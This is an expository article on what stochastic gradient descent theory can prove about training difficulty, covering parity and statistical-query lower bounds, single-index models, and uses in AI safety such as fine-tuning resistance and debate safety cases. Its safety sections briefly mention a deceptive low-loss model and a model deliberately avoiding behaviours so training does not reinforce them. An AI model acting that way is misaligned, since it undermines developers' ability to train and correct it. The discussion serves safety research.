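# What the theory of stochastic gradient descent can prove about how hard a behaviour is to train

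## What a guarantee about training difficulty claims

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants train almost all modern AI models. SGD repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model, each chosen so that the model does a little better on a few sampled examples. How long this takes depends on what the model has to learn, and mathematicians have proved upper and lower bounds for simplified versions of the procedure. A hardness guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, training needs at least a given number of steps or samples, or succeeds with at most a given probability. A convergence guarantee is a proof that training reaches a given performance within a stated number of steps. Researchers in AI safety would like to have both, for different behaviours, but much of the difficulty lies in the assumptions behind the proofs.

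### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The architecture is the layout of operations that turns an input and the weights into an output, and it determines which functions the network can compute at some setting of the weights. Training is a search for weights that give a low loss. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over examples. If the model predicts a number, the loss is usually the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, called the label.

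The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss rises when that weight alone increases. A small move against the gradient lowers the loss. One step of SGD draws a batch of examples from the training data, computes the gradient g on that batch, and replaces the weights w by w − ηg. The learning rate η scales the step. A very small η makes training slow, while a very large one can make the loss grow because the step overshoots. Since the batch is a random sample, g is a noisy estimate of the population gradient, which averages over the whole data distribution.

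The initialisation is the setting of the weights before the first training step, and it is usually random. Fine-tuning uses the same training procedure but starts from a model that has already been through a long earlier training run, called pretraining, and usually uses a new, much smaller dataset. A theorem about random starting weights therefore does not cover fine-tuning.

### Three forms of claim

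The most basic hardness guarantee is a lower bound on the number of training steps. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved one for about the simplest deep network possible, a product of k weights, where k is the depth. With one training example, whose input is 1 and label is −1, the loss is (w₁w₂⋯wₖ + 1)². An obvious solution is to set one weight to −1 and the others to 1. But if the weights start as independent random values with mean zero and variance one, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a solution grows exponentially with k, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in k.

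Training is slow because the slope with respect to any one weight contains the product of all the other weights. A Gaussian weight with variance one has an average size just under 0.8, so at depth 100 the product of the other 99 has an average size below 0.8⁹⁹, or about 2.5 parts in ten billion. Every step is about that small. The laborious part of the proof shows that the slopes stay tiny everywhere near the starting point, so training cannot drift into a steeper area and speed up.

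Other hardness guarantees put an upper bound on a probability. Someone designates a set of weight settings as bad, for example those at which a code-writing model inserts a hidden backdoor, and asks how likely the weights are to be in that set during training. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, treats training as Langevin dynamics (gradient descent in continuous time with added Gaussian noise) and bounds this probability at every moment of the run. Training can pass through the bad set without ending in it, as the paper's smallest example shows. The example has a single weight w with loss w²/2, training starts at w = 10, and the bad set is the interval from 4 to 6. Once the weight has settled around zero, the probability that it is in that interval is about 3 in 100,000, but at one moment on the way down the probability is about 75%. A bound on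 the settled state alone would therefore not apply if a developer stopped training early or deployed an intermediate version.

Convergence guarantees put an upper bound on training time. The classical ones assume a convex loss, meaning that a straight line between two points on the loss surface never runs below the surface. If the curvature also lies between m and M in every direction, with m above zero, the bound follows from two inequalities. Because the curvature is at most M, a gradient step with learning rate 1/M lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2M), where g is the gradient. Because the curvature is at least m, |g|² is at least 2m times the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction m/M of the gap. If M is 100 times m, about 690 steps are enough to cut the gap a thousandfold from any starting point.

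Estimating the gradient from batches adds sampling noise, and the learning rate has to be small enough to limit the error this causes. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) collects proofs of this type, and *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) develops the stochastic case as a course. Both also cover the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which assumes the second inequality directly and so holds for some non-convex losses.

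A network may train fast even if nobody can prove that it will, so the lack of a convergence guarantee does not amount to a hardness guarantee. A convergence guarantee needs only one choice of learning rate and starting point that works, whereas the value of a hardness guarantee depends on how wide a range of choices it rules out. Shamir's theorem covers every learning rate up to a bound that grows exponentially with depth, but it is more limited in other respects, as the next example shows.

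### What a claim depends on

With two weights, the same network has loss (w₁w₂ + 1)². Shamir remarks in a footnote that gradient descent with small steps converges to (0, 0) from any start with w₁ = w₂ > 0. Both slopes are zero there, and the loss is 1. Equal weights receive equal updates, so they stay equal and their product never becomes negative. The network therefore never reaches the label −1, however long it trains, which is about as strong as a hardness guarantee can be.

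It is also very fragile. If the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.9 instead, training succeeds: with small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays close to 0.19, which excludes (0, 0), and the weights end near 1.05 and −0.95. Changing the optimiser to add a little independent noise to each update also makes the weights unequal. If the data changes so that the label is +1, the equal start does no harm. If the architecture has only a single weight, the loss is (w + 1)², which is convex. The result also depends on the training budget. If the two weights start out different by one part in a million, the difference grows roughly like e²ᵗ, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The difference takes about 7 units of t to become noticeable, so a run stopped earlier will look like a permanent failure.

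The scale of the initialisation can matter as much as its symmetry. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) solves a model in which each coefficient σ of a linear predictor is the N-th power of a weight, where N is the depth. Training moves σ towards its correct value σ* at the speed σ^(2−2/N)·(σ* − σ). The first factor is 1 at depth 1, but at greater depths it is close to zero whenever σ is, so a small coefficient grows slowly. For σ* = 1, the exact solutions give the following times for σ to reach 1/2.

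| Depth N | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| infinite (limit) | about 1,005 | about 10 |

The columns are safer to compare than the rows, because the slowdown with depth depends partly on how the loss is scaled. Gissin and colleagues divide the loss by N² to put different depths on similar time scales. On the ordinary squared loss with the same learning rate, a network of depth N would move N² times faster. The hundredfold difference between the two starts in the bottom row does not depend on this scaling.

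In this model, a network of any depth can represent any non-negative coefficient, and the loss averages over the entire distribution, so neither expressive power nor the amount of data is a limit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, separates three kinds of error. Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best possible weights. Statistical error comes from estimating the loss on a finite sample. Optimisation error is the gap between the weights the algorithm returns and the best weights for that sample. In a hardness guarantee, "hard to learn" refers to optimisation error.

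For neural networks in general, the difficulty lies in finding the weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) restates the known results that networks of polynomial size can express any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, and that the number of examples they need grows only polynomially with their size. Finding the best-fitting weights, however, is NP-hard in the worst case. Some hardness guarantees are stated as a number of samples, but this is the number that a particular algorithm uses, which can be far more than would be enough to identify the target in principle.

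Almost every result of this kind has two further limits. First, "exponential in k" leaves out the constants needed to calculate the number of steps for a given network. Second, a theorem about a toy model may not extend to larger models. Shamir tested whether his does by running experiments with 25 × 25 matrices in place of single weights, at depths 2 to 8, with 50 runs per setting and a limit of a billion steps. He concluded that the exponential growth can occur there too, at least in some cases, but added that noise, adaptive step sizes or another initialisation might avoid it.

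### Two safety uses

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a proof that training it to behave harmfully takes more steps than an attacker can run would be a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that funds outside research on alignment, comes close to requesting such a proof. Its *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists as an open problem how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether analysis can put an upper limit on that rate. Such a limit would give a minimum number of steps needed to remove the constraints.

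The attacker, however, chooses the optimiser, the learning rate, the data and the budget, and may alter the weights by hand before starting. In the two-weight example, a nudge of 0.1 to one weight was enough. A developer worried about her own training run is in a better position because she picks the settings, and Oberman's bound applies to her case. But the bound assumes that bad weights produce a higher loss, and Oberman points out that a deceptive model with a low loss violates this assumption by definition.

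The other use needs a proof that training toward a desired behaviour has finished. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit example. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In debate training, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge picks the winner, and reinforcement learning rewards it. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy. The paper's safety case needs four claims: that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy; that in any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases; that further training during deployment keeps the error rate low; and that errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

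Only the first claim concerns training difficulty, but the other three are of little use without it. Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for it. To show that training has settled at all, they would point to diminishing returns and outputs that look roughly reasonable. To show that SGD can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time, they cite a theorem that certain games are solvable in polynomial time, but they note that it applies only to games small enough to write out as a table, which debate is not. They suspect that the time needed may be fairly long, because turning a model's rules of thumb into deductive arguments might take enormous argument trees. They have no good evidence that SGD won't stop at a local minimum.

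Shamir's network shows why diminishing returns are weak evidence that training is near a solution. When its weights start close to 1, their product soon collapses toward zero, and the loss stays near 1 for a time exponential in the depth, until one weight turns negative and the loss falls. During that time the learning curve is flat, though the network is still far from a solution. Honest debate could also be slow to train in this way, and a theorem broad enough to prove that every harmful behaviour is slow to train might well prove the same of honest debate.

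Convergence is also not enough if training never tried the better strategies. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing high reward from unexplored strategies. A model might even avoid some behaviour deliberately so that training does not reinforce it. One test they suggest is to train one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that it had not been missing better strategies. They do not know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap in the sketch.

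Existing theory offers limited help, as Pfau (2025) acknowledged in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the same programme. He said that SGD has been proved to converge efficiently for convex losses, but that the losses of today's models are usually not convex. He proposed using singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the loss around its minima, to find a principled way to perturb the weights and check that apparently converged performance is robust, but said "we're pretty far from such results". The research agenda that UK AISI's alignment team published in 2025 states more bluntly that learning theory can promise near-optimal convergence only if everything is convex. That is slightly too strict, because the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also guarantees convergence for some non-convex losses, but somebody would still have to prove that debate training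 satisfies it.

Debate has a further problem that a single loss does not have, because the two players' updates can together move them away from equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize the product xy while the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0), and each player's objective is linear in the variable they control. If both take gradient steps at once with learning rate η, every step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so they spiral outward. A convergence guarantee for debate therefore has to be a theorem about the game, since analysing each player's problem separately would miss this.

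UK AISI wants to know whether learning theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether there is a critical learning rate for debate fine-tuning that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium in which honesty is optimal. It also asks for models of training dynamics that can predict where a given configuration will end up, and for a systematic catalogue of the practices that theory tends to leave out, such as momentum, learning-rate schedules, normalisation and the noise from small batches. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), a call for theorists who had not worked on safety before, lists learning dynamics as a core theme of the institute's £15 million Alignment Project.

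## When the gradient says almost nothing about the target

The product network in Shamir's theorem trains slowly because of its initial weights, and better initial weights fix the problem. Other targets, of which parity is the standard example, are slow to learn from almost any initial weights, because the gradient is nearly the same whichever target function is the correct one.

### The parity problem

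An input x is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Someone secretly picks a set S of k positions. The label, written χ_S(x), is the product of the bits in those positions, so it is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise. The learner sees labelled examples and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

With d = 100 and k = 10 there are about 1.73 × 10¹³ possible sets, but very little data is enough to identify the right one. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 44 examples leave about one wrong set on average and 60 almost certainly leave none. Finding the right set can also be fast. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each example gives a linear equation for S in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations with slightly more than 100 examples. A small network can also represent the parity. *Hardness of Learning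 Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a construction with one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A nearly correct guess can predict no better than chance. Suppose a learner guesses a set S′ that shares nine of its ten positions with S. The product of χ_S and χ_S′ is then the product of the two bits on which the sets differ, and this averages to zero. The guess is therefore right on exactly half of all inputs, as it would be if the sets shared no positions. The same holds for any two different sets, and mathematicians call functions whose product averages to zero orthogonal.

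### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned orthogonality into a bound on the gradient. Take any network with output p(x), fix its weights, and use the squared loss ½E[(p(x) − χ_S(x))²], where E is the average over inputs. Let g_j(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to weight j. The slope of the loss in that weight is

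E[p(x)g_j(x)] − E[χ_S(x)g_j(x)].

Only the subtracted term contains S, so everything the slope reveals about the target is in the correlation between χ_S and g_j. Because the parities are orthogonal and have average square 1, they behave like perpendicular axes. The squares of g_j's correlations with all of them can add up to at most E[g_j²], just as the squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length. If there are N possible sets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most E[g_j²]/N. Adding this up over all the weights gives

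average over S of |∇F_S − a|² ≤ G²/N,

where ∇F_S is the population gradient when the target is χ_S, a is the part that all targets share, and G² is the sum of the E[g_j²]. The variance of the gradient over targets can't be larger than this. Depth, width and activation function affect the bound only through G, and a similar argument covers the usual classification losses.

For d = 100 and k = 10, √N is about 4.2 million, so the part of the gradient that depends on S has a typical size of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ G. The label's contribution to the gradient on a single example has size about G, and almost all of it is sampling noise. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the noise to about G/√B. For a typical weight, the noise falls to the size of the part that depends on S only when B is about N, or 17 trillion examples. At a million examples per second, that one step would take about 200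 days. Combining the slopes of many weights can reduce the number of examples needed, but not by enough to make the step practical for an ordinary network.

This calculation assumes the weights are fixed before S is drawn, but during training they could come to depend on S. To cover a whole run, suppose that errors in the gradient hide any difference smaller than ε. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gradient is further than ε from a for at most a fraction G²/(Nε²) of the sets. For all the other sets, the step can be the same as if the labels were coin flips, so the weights reach the same next point and the same argument applies there. After T steps, at most a fraction TG²/(Nε²) of the sets have had any effect on the weights, where G is now an upper limit along the path. The precision of the gradient therefore matters as much as the number of steps. If ε is a thousandth of G, T has to reach about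 17 million before that fraction can reach 1, but if ε is a millionth of G, the bound no longer rules out success after 17 steps.

### The statistical query model

The argument about T steps is a version of an older one. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, introduced the statistical query (SQ) model to study which learning algorithms still work when some labels are wrong. An SQ algorithm submits a function q of an input and its label, together with a tolerance τ, and gets back a number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution, possibly the least helpful number in that range. It never sees individual examples. Kearns proved that any class of targets that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from examples with randomly flipped labels. He also proved that no algorithm can learn parities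 efficiently from statistical queries.

A gradient step can be treated as a set of queries, one for each weight, so a network with a million weights makes a million queries per step. Each query q is the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The average of q is that weight's entry in the population gradient, which the batch estimates with some error. The tolerance τ stands in for the batch size, because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, times a logarithmic factor if many estimates have to be right at once. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (Feldman, 2016) also uses this correspondence.

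The difficulty of a class of targets depends on its SQ dimension, the largest number s such that the class contains s functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/s in size. The N parities on k bits are uncorrelated with one another, so their SQ dimension is N. For parities on any number of bits, it is 2^d. Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states the main lower bound, which Blum and colleagues proved in 1994. An algorithm that never uses a tolerance below τ needs at least (sτ² − 1)/2 queries to find a function whose correlation with the label is at least τ. For d = 100 and k = 10, the bound gives these numbers.

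| Tolerance τ | Examples per query, about 1/τ² | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 thousand | 870 million |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 8.7 million |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 87,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 trillion | 8 |

For parities the proof is short. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) asks only for the correlation E[h(x)y] between the label y and a chosen function h with values between −1 and 1. The squares of h's correlations with all N parities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² of the correlations can exceed τ in size. An answer of 0 eliminates only the parities with those correlations. At τ = 0.001, each such answer eliminates at most a million of the 17 trillion sets, so the algorithm needs about 17 million queries to eliminate nearly all of them. (The general theorem's bound is weaker by a factor of two.) Restricting the algorithm to CSQs takes away almost none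 of its power here. Bshouty and Feldman showed in 2002 that when the labels are ±1 and the input distribution is known, any statistical query splits into two correlations with the label and two averages that do not involve the label. With real-valued labels, general queries can be much more powerful than CSQs.

The theorem counts queries rather than steps, which weakens it for large networks. At τ = 0.001, a network with ten million weights would make the minimum number of queries in a single step. In practice many of these queries are nearly identical, and *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses this to derive a bound. It replaces width with an effective width, which does not count neurons with nearly identical activity separately, and shows that a certain type of learner needs an initial effective width that grows with the SQ dimension. Below that threshold,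 different targets can produce the same all-zero gradients, so training makes no progress that depends on the target.

Sharing a batch among queries also explains why some papers put the difficulty of learning a parity at d^k and others at d^(k−1). *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reviews both figures. The first, on the order of d^k, is the number of queries, and the second is the number of samples. One batch can answer a query about each of a neuron's d input weights, which reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of d.

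How far the theorem applies to actual training depends on the kind of error in the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the lower bounds apply most cleanly to noisy population gradient descent, which follows the population gradient and adds independent Gaussian noise. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* proves that no network trained this way learns parities in polynomially many steps. In SGD, the error is sampling noise instead. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between the lower bounds and SGD tenuous, partly because SGD can learn parities with a contrived network.

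The bound is only partly due to the worst-case errors of the SQ model. Reyzin also reports a theorem about honest queries, which are answered with the average of q over a fresh sample. A learner using these queries still needs a total number of examples at least on the order of the SQ dimension. The theorem does not apply to SGD because SGD computes the slopes of all its weights on the same examples.

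### Experiments with SGD

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have this problem. They included each position in S with probability one half, so k was usually near d/2, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. Around d = 30, where there are about a billion possible sets, they saw no improvement over chance in a reasonable time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* reports a similar failure with image inputs. Neither experiment rules out very slow learning.

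SGD does succeed if k is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits among 10, 20 or 30. The networks included ordinary two-layer ones with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions, and products of linear functions. They also varied the loss function, the initialisation and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). For every combination, SGD with at least one of four learning rates reached zero errors on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

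The number of steps grew roughly like d^O(k), a power of d whose exponent is proportional to k, which is also how the SQ lower bound grows. For most of a run the error stayed near 50%, and then it fell quickly. It would be natural to suppose that SGD was wandering at random until it hit on the right set. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

- A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but in a million runs they saw no such early successes.
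- The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples SGD happened to draw.
- Running more random searches in parallel would keep shortening the wait, whereas making the network wider stopped helping after a point.

They also looked for progress inside the network. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew during the plateau, and it distinguished training on a parity from training on pure noise.

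The population gradient explains where this progress comes from. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, with a loss equal to minus the label times the output, the slope in weight i is −E[χ_S(x)·x_i·1(Σx > 0)]. The last factor is a majority vote, equal to 1 if most input bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. If i belongs to S, multiplying χ_S by x_i cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If i doesn't belong to S, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights have steeper slopes. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. For d = 101 and k = 10, the standard formula gives slopes of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the relevant weights and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the others. This difference identifies the relevant bits, but detecting it in a single step would take hundreds of trillions of examples.

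Barak and colleagues used the gap to prove that SGD learns any parity of k bits, for even k, with a two-layer ReLU network. The theorem requires a width somewhat more than 2^k, a batch size of the order of d^k, and a special initialisation with first-layer weights of ±1. With such a large batch, the relevant bits emerge in one step. The theorem therefore does not explain why the experiments worked with batches as small as one example or with Gaussian initial weights.

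They could follow the whole course of training for a simpler network. The inputs form k groups of m bits each, with one relevant bit per group, and the network outputs the product of k linear functions, one per group. With the same loss as before, the population gradient changes only the k relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal, and their common value u grows at rate u^(k−1), the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. Growth is therefore slow at first and then very fast, and for k ≥ 3 the time left before u becomes infinite is proportional to u^−(k−2).

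The predictions become noticeably better than chance only when u is comparable to the combined effect of the irrelevant weights in its group, which is about √m. By then, only a fraction of about m^(1−k/2) of the total time remains, or about 1% for k = 4 and groups of 100 bits. The accuracy therefore stays close to 50% for nearly the whole run, even though the weights move towards the solution throughout.

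These experiments were small. With k = 4 and d = 30 there are only 27,405 possible sets, so 100,000 steps is no fewer than an exhaustive search would take. Barak and colleagues found that the exponent got worse on larger inputs. Their results support d^O(k) for small cases, but it is uncertain how close SGD stays to the lower bound as d grows.

Networks trained on a limited set of reused examples, rather than on new ones, often memorised the examples first and learned the rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Later researchers have studied sparse parities mainly because of this delay. For instance, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares ordinary SGD on the task with a modified version intended to shorten the delay. The paper uses a fixed set of examples and batches of 32, so it tests the optimiser on a related problem and does not repeat the measurement of how training time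 grows with d and k.

### Some target, most targets or a given target

A theorem that a class of targets is hard may mean only that every algorithm fails on at least one target in the class. For example, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn, in polynomially many steps, all the functions that ReLU networks of width proportional to d can express, because parities are among them. The paper points out that most of these functions may still be easy. Reyzin's survey similarly shows that decision trees as a class are hard for SQ algorithms, because a tree with n nodes can encode a parity of about log n bits. Such worst-case results give little information about any particular behaviour that a developer wants to prevent.

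The gradient-variance bound is an average-case result showing that a given algorithm with errors of size ε fails on nearly all parities unless it takes enough steps. A randomly chosen S is therefore hard with high probability. But the bound can't show that one specified S is hard, because an algorithm could start with weights that already encode it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the parity of all d bits, which has no secret subset, is learnable with a suitable recurrent network that reads its input bit by bit.

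But that same parity is hard to learn in practice with standard networks. To explain this, Shoshani and Shamir proved a hardness guarantee for any fixed S that is large enough. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, Gaussian initial weights, and gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. The loss is again minus the average of label times output, so a perfect network has a loss of −1 and a useless one has a loss of 0. Unless T is exponentially large in k, the loss after T steps is still within e^(−k/18) of zero with probability close to 1.

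The proof averages over weights instead of targets. The gradients in the first layer depend on correlations between χ_S and functions that indicate which side of a plane the input lies on. Shoshani and Shamir show that, if the plane passes through the origin and has a random Gaussian direction, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). Some planes have much larger correlations, such as those whose weights are equal on S and zero elsewhere. But apart from the effect of the tiny gradients, the noise keeps the distribution of the weights spherically symmetric, so training resembles a random walk that rarely reaches such a plane.

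Because the theorem is about one target, it has to restrict the algorithm, and it may not hold for another initialisation or activation function. Its constants are also far from what experiments show. For noise of standard deviation 1, a network of 3,001 neurons, 3,000 input bits and a million steps, the theorem requires k to be at least about 2,260. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training fail at d = 30. The theorem explains why the difficulty grows exponentially, but it gives no guarantee for networks of the size they tested.

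### Cryptographic hardness

All the bounds so far apply to learners that use their data in restricted ways, so they don't cover Gaussian elimination, which works with individual examples. But a little label noise makes elimination fail, because it adds equations together. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 20 equations is correct with probability of only about 50.6%, barely better than guessing. Cryptographers call finding S from such data "learning parity with noise", and they have built encryption schemes on the belief that it is hard.

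For parities of k bits, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the conjecture that no algorithm with running time d^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k, can reliably tell noisy parity labels from coin flips. The algorithm may use as many examples as it has time to read. If the conjecture is true, it limits every efficient learner, including any network with any optimiser, and not only those that use averages. It is also an average-case claim, which encryption requires because a typical key must be safe, not just a few rare ones.

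Nobody has proved that noisy parities are hard for every efficient learner. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find the set of bits whose parity best fits the noisy labels. The evidence for hardness is that decades of attempts have not produced an efficient algorithm, but there has been some progress. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) describes an algorithm for parities of any size that runs in slightly less than exponential time. Parities on only the first O(log d · log log d) bits are therefore learnable in polynomial time despite the noise, though no efficient SQ algorithm can learn them. So SQ hardness alone does not show that a noisy problem is hard for every learner.

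The conjecture also allows for algorithms much faster than exhaustive search. For example, it would be consistent with an algorithm that takes d^(k/2) steps, which is ten billion for d = 100 and k = 10. Even checking all 17 trillion sets against a few hundred noisy examples is feasible on modern hardware. A practical barrier therefore requires a larger k and d, and an estimate of how much computation the best known attack would need.

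A barrier of this type would have an advantage over the others against someone fine-tuning a model, because it would hold however the attacker changed the training or the weights. But it depends on the attacker not knowing S. An attacker who knows S can write the parity directly into the weights, and one who can get labels for intermediate steps, such as the product of two of the secret bits, has a much easier problem.

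## How the structure of the target sets the number of samples

The difficulty of learning a parity depends mainly on how many bits it involves. Most targets have more structure than a parity, and SGD can exploit some of it. With 1,000 inputs, SGD can need a thousand times as many examples to learn one target as another, even when both depend on the same three bits. The simplest theory of such differences covers targets that depend on a single direction in the input space.

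### Single-index targets

Let the input x be a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input has the label f(u·x), where u is a hidden direction, a vector of length 1, and u·x is the component of x along u. This target is called a single-index model. A multi-index model has a few hidden directions instead of one. In the simplest case, the learner knows f but not u, and trains a single neuron f(w·x) whose weight vector w also has length 1.

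How long SGD takes to find u depends on how f decomposes into Hermite polynomials. The first few are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

If z is Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, so they are orthogonal, like parities on random bits. Dividing He_j by √(j!) gives a polynomial h_j whose square averages to 1. Any f whose square has a finite average can then be written as a sum c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, called its Hermite expansion. The information exponent k of f is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which c_j is not zero.

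The ReLU and the sigmoid have information exponent 1. Both z² and |z| have exponent 2, because a symmetric function has no linear part. Similar-looking functions can have different exponents. The cube z³ equals He₃ + 3He₁, so its exponent is 1, but z³ − 3z is He₃ and has exponent 3. Barzilai and Shamir give z²·exp(−z²) as an example with exponent 4, because it is symmetric and its degree-2 coefficient is zero. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that a polynomial's exponent is never larger than its degree.

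### The slow start

The overlap m = w·u measures how close the neuron is to the solution, which is at m = 1. At overlap m, the correlation between h_j(w·x) and h_j(u·x) is m^j, and polynomials of different degrees have correlation zero. The average squared error is therefore

L(m) = 2c₁²(1 − m) + 2c₂²(1 − m²) + 2c₃²(1 − m³) + …

The slope that pushes m upwards is 2c₁² + 4c₂²m + 6c₃²m² + …. When m is small, the first nonzero term dominates. If that term has coefficient c_k, the slope is about C·m^(k−1), with C = 2k·c_k².

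At the start m is indeed small. The squares of w's overlaps with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random w typically has an overlap of about d^(−1/2) with u, or 0.032 for d = 1,000. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and if we ignore sampling noise for now, the overlap follows

dm/dt = C·m^(k−1).

(Keeping w at length 1 adds a factor of 1 − m², which is close to 1 until late in training.) The relevant weights in Barak and colleagues' product network grew according to the same equation. With C = 1 and starting overlap m₀, the solutions are as follows.

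| k | Overlap at time t | Time to find u | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₀ + t | about 1 | 1 |
| 2 | m₀·eᵗ | (log d)/2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | m₀/(1 − m₀t) | d^(1/2) | 32 |
| 4 | m₀/(1 − 2m₀²t)^(1/2) | d/2 | 500 |

For larger k the time is d^((k−2)/2)/(k − 2), and the overlap stays small for nearly all of it. With k = 4 and d = 1,000, the overlap takes three quarters of the total time to double from 0.032 to 0.063, and it has only reached 0.32 after 99% of the time.

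### From time to samples

A real run follows noisy gradients. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses online SGD, which uses one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. The slope in the direction of u, computed from one example, has a random error of about constant size. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the useful part of the slope starts at only about m₀³, or 0.00003.

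The learning rate η has to be small enough for the errors to average out. After T steps they have moved the overlap by about η√T in a random direction, and this should not exceed the starting overlap d^(−1/2). But the run must also last long enough, so ηT has to reach the time in the table, which is about d^((k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3. Dividing the second condition by the first gives √T ≥ d^((k−1)/2), and therefore

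T ≥ d^(k−1), with η of about d^(−k/2).

Another effect of the noise leads to the same limit on η. Each step adds random movement in the other d − 1 directions, which makes w longer, and scaling w back to length 1 shrinks its overlap with u. Over T steps the overlap shrinks by a fraction of about η²dT/2, which stays moderate only if η√T is at most about d^(−1/2).

Ben Arous and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. Up to constants, online SGD needs at least d samples for k = 1, d·log d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. The number they prove sufficient is larger by a factor of log d for k = 2 and (log d)² for k ≥ 3. With well below the required number of samples, the overlap stays close to zero for the whole run. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) gives the same d·log d for quadratic targets and traces the logarithm to the time the overlap takes to grow from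 its random starting value.

For d = 1,000, these formulas give about a thousand samples for k = 1, seven thousand for k = 2, a million for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4. The formulas omit constants that could change each figure a great deal, so the growth with d is more reliable than the figures. For k ≥ 3, the lower bound of d^(k−1) samples assumes that the learning rate is no larger than the noise condition allows. If the learning rate can be as large as order 1/d, Ben Arous and colleagues can rule out success only below about d^(k/2) samples, which for k = 4 is a million rather than a billion. Barzilai and Shamir have since proved the d^(k−1) bound for SGD without the rescaling of w.

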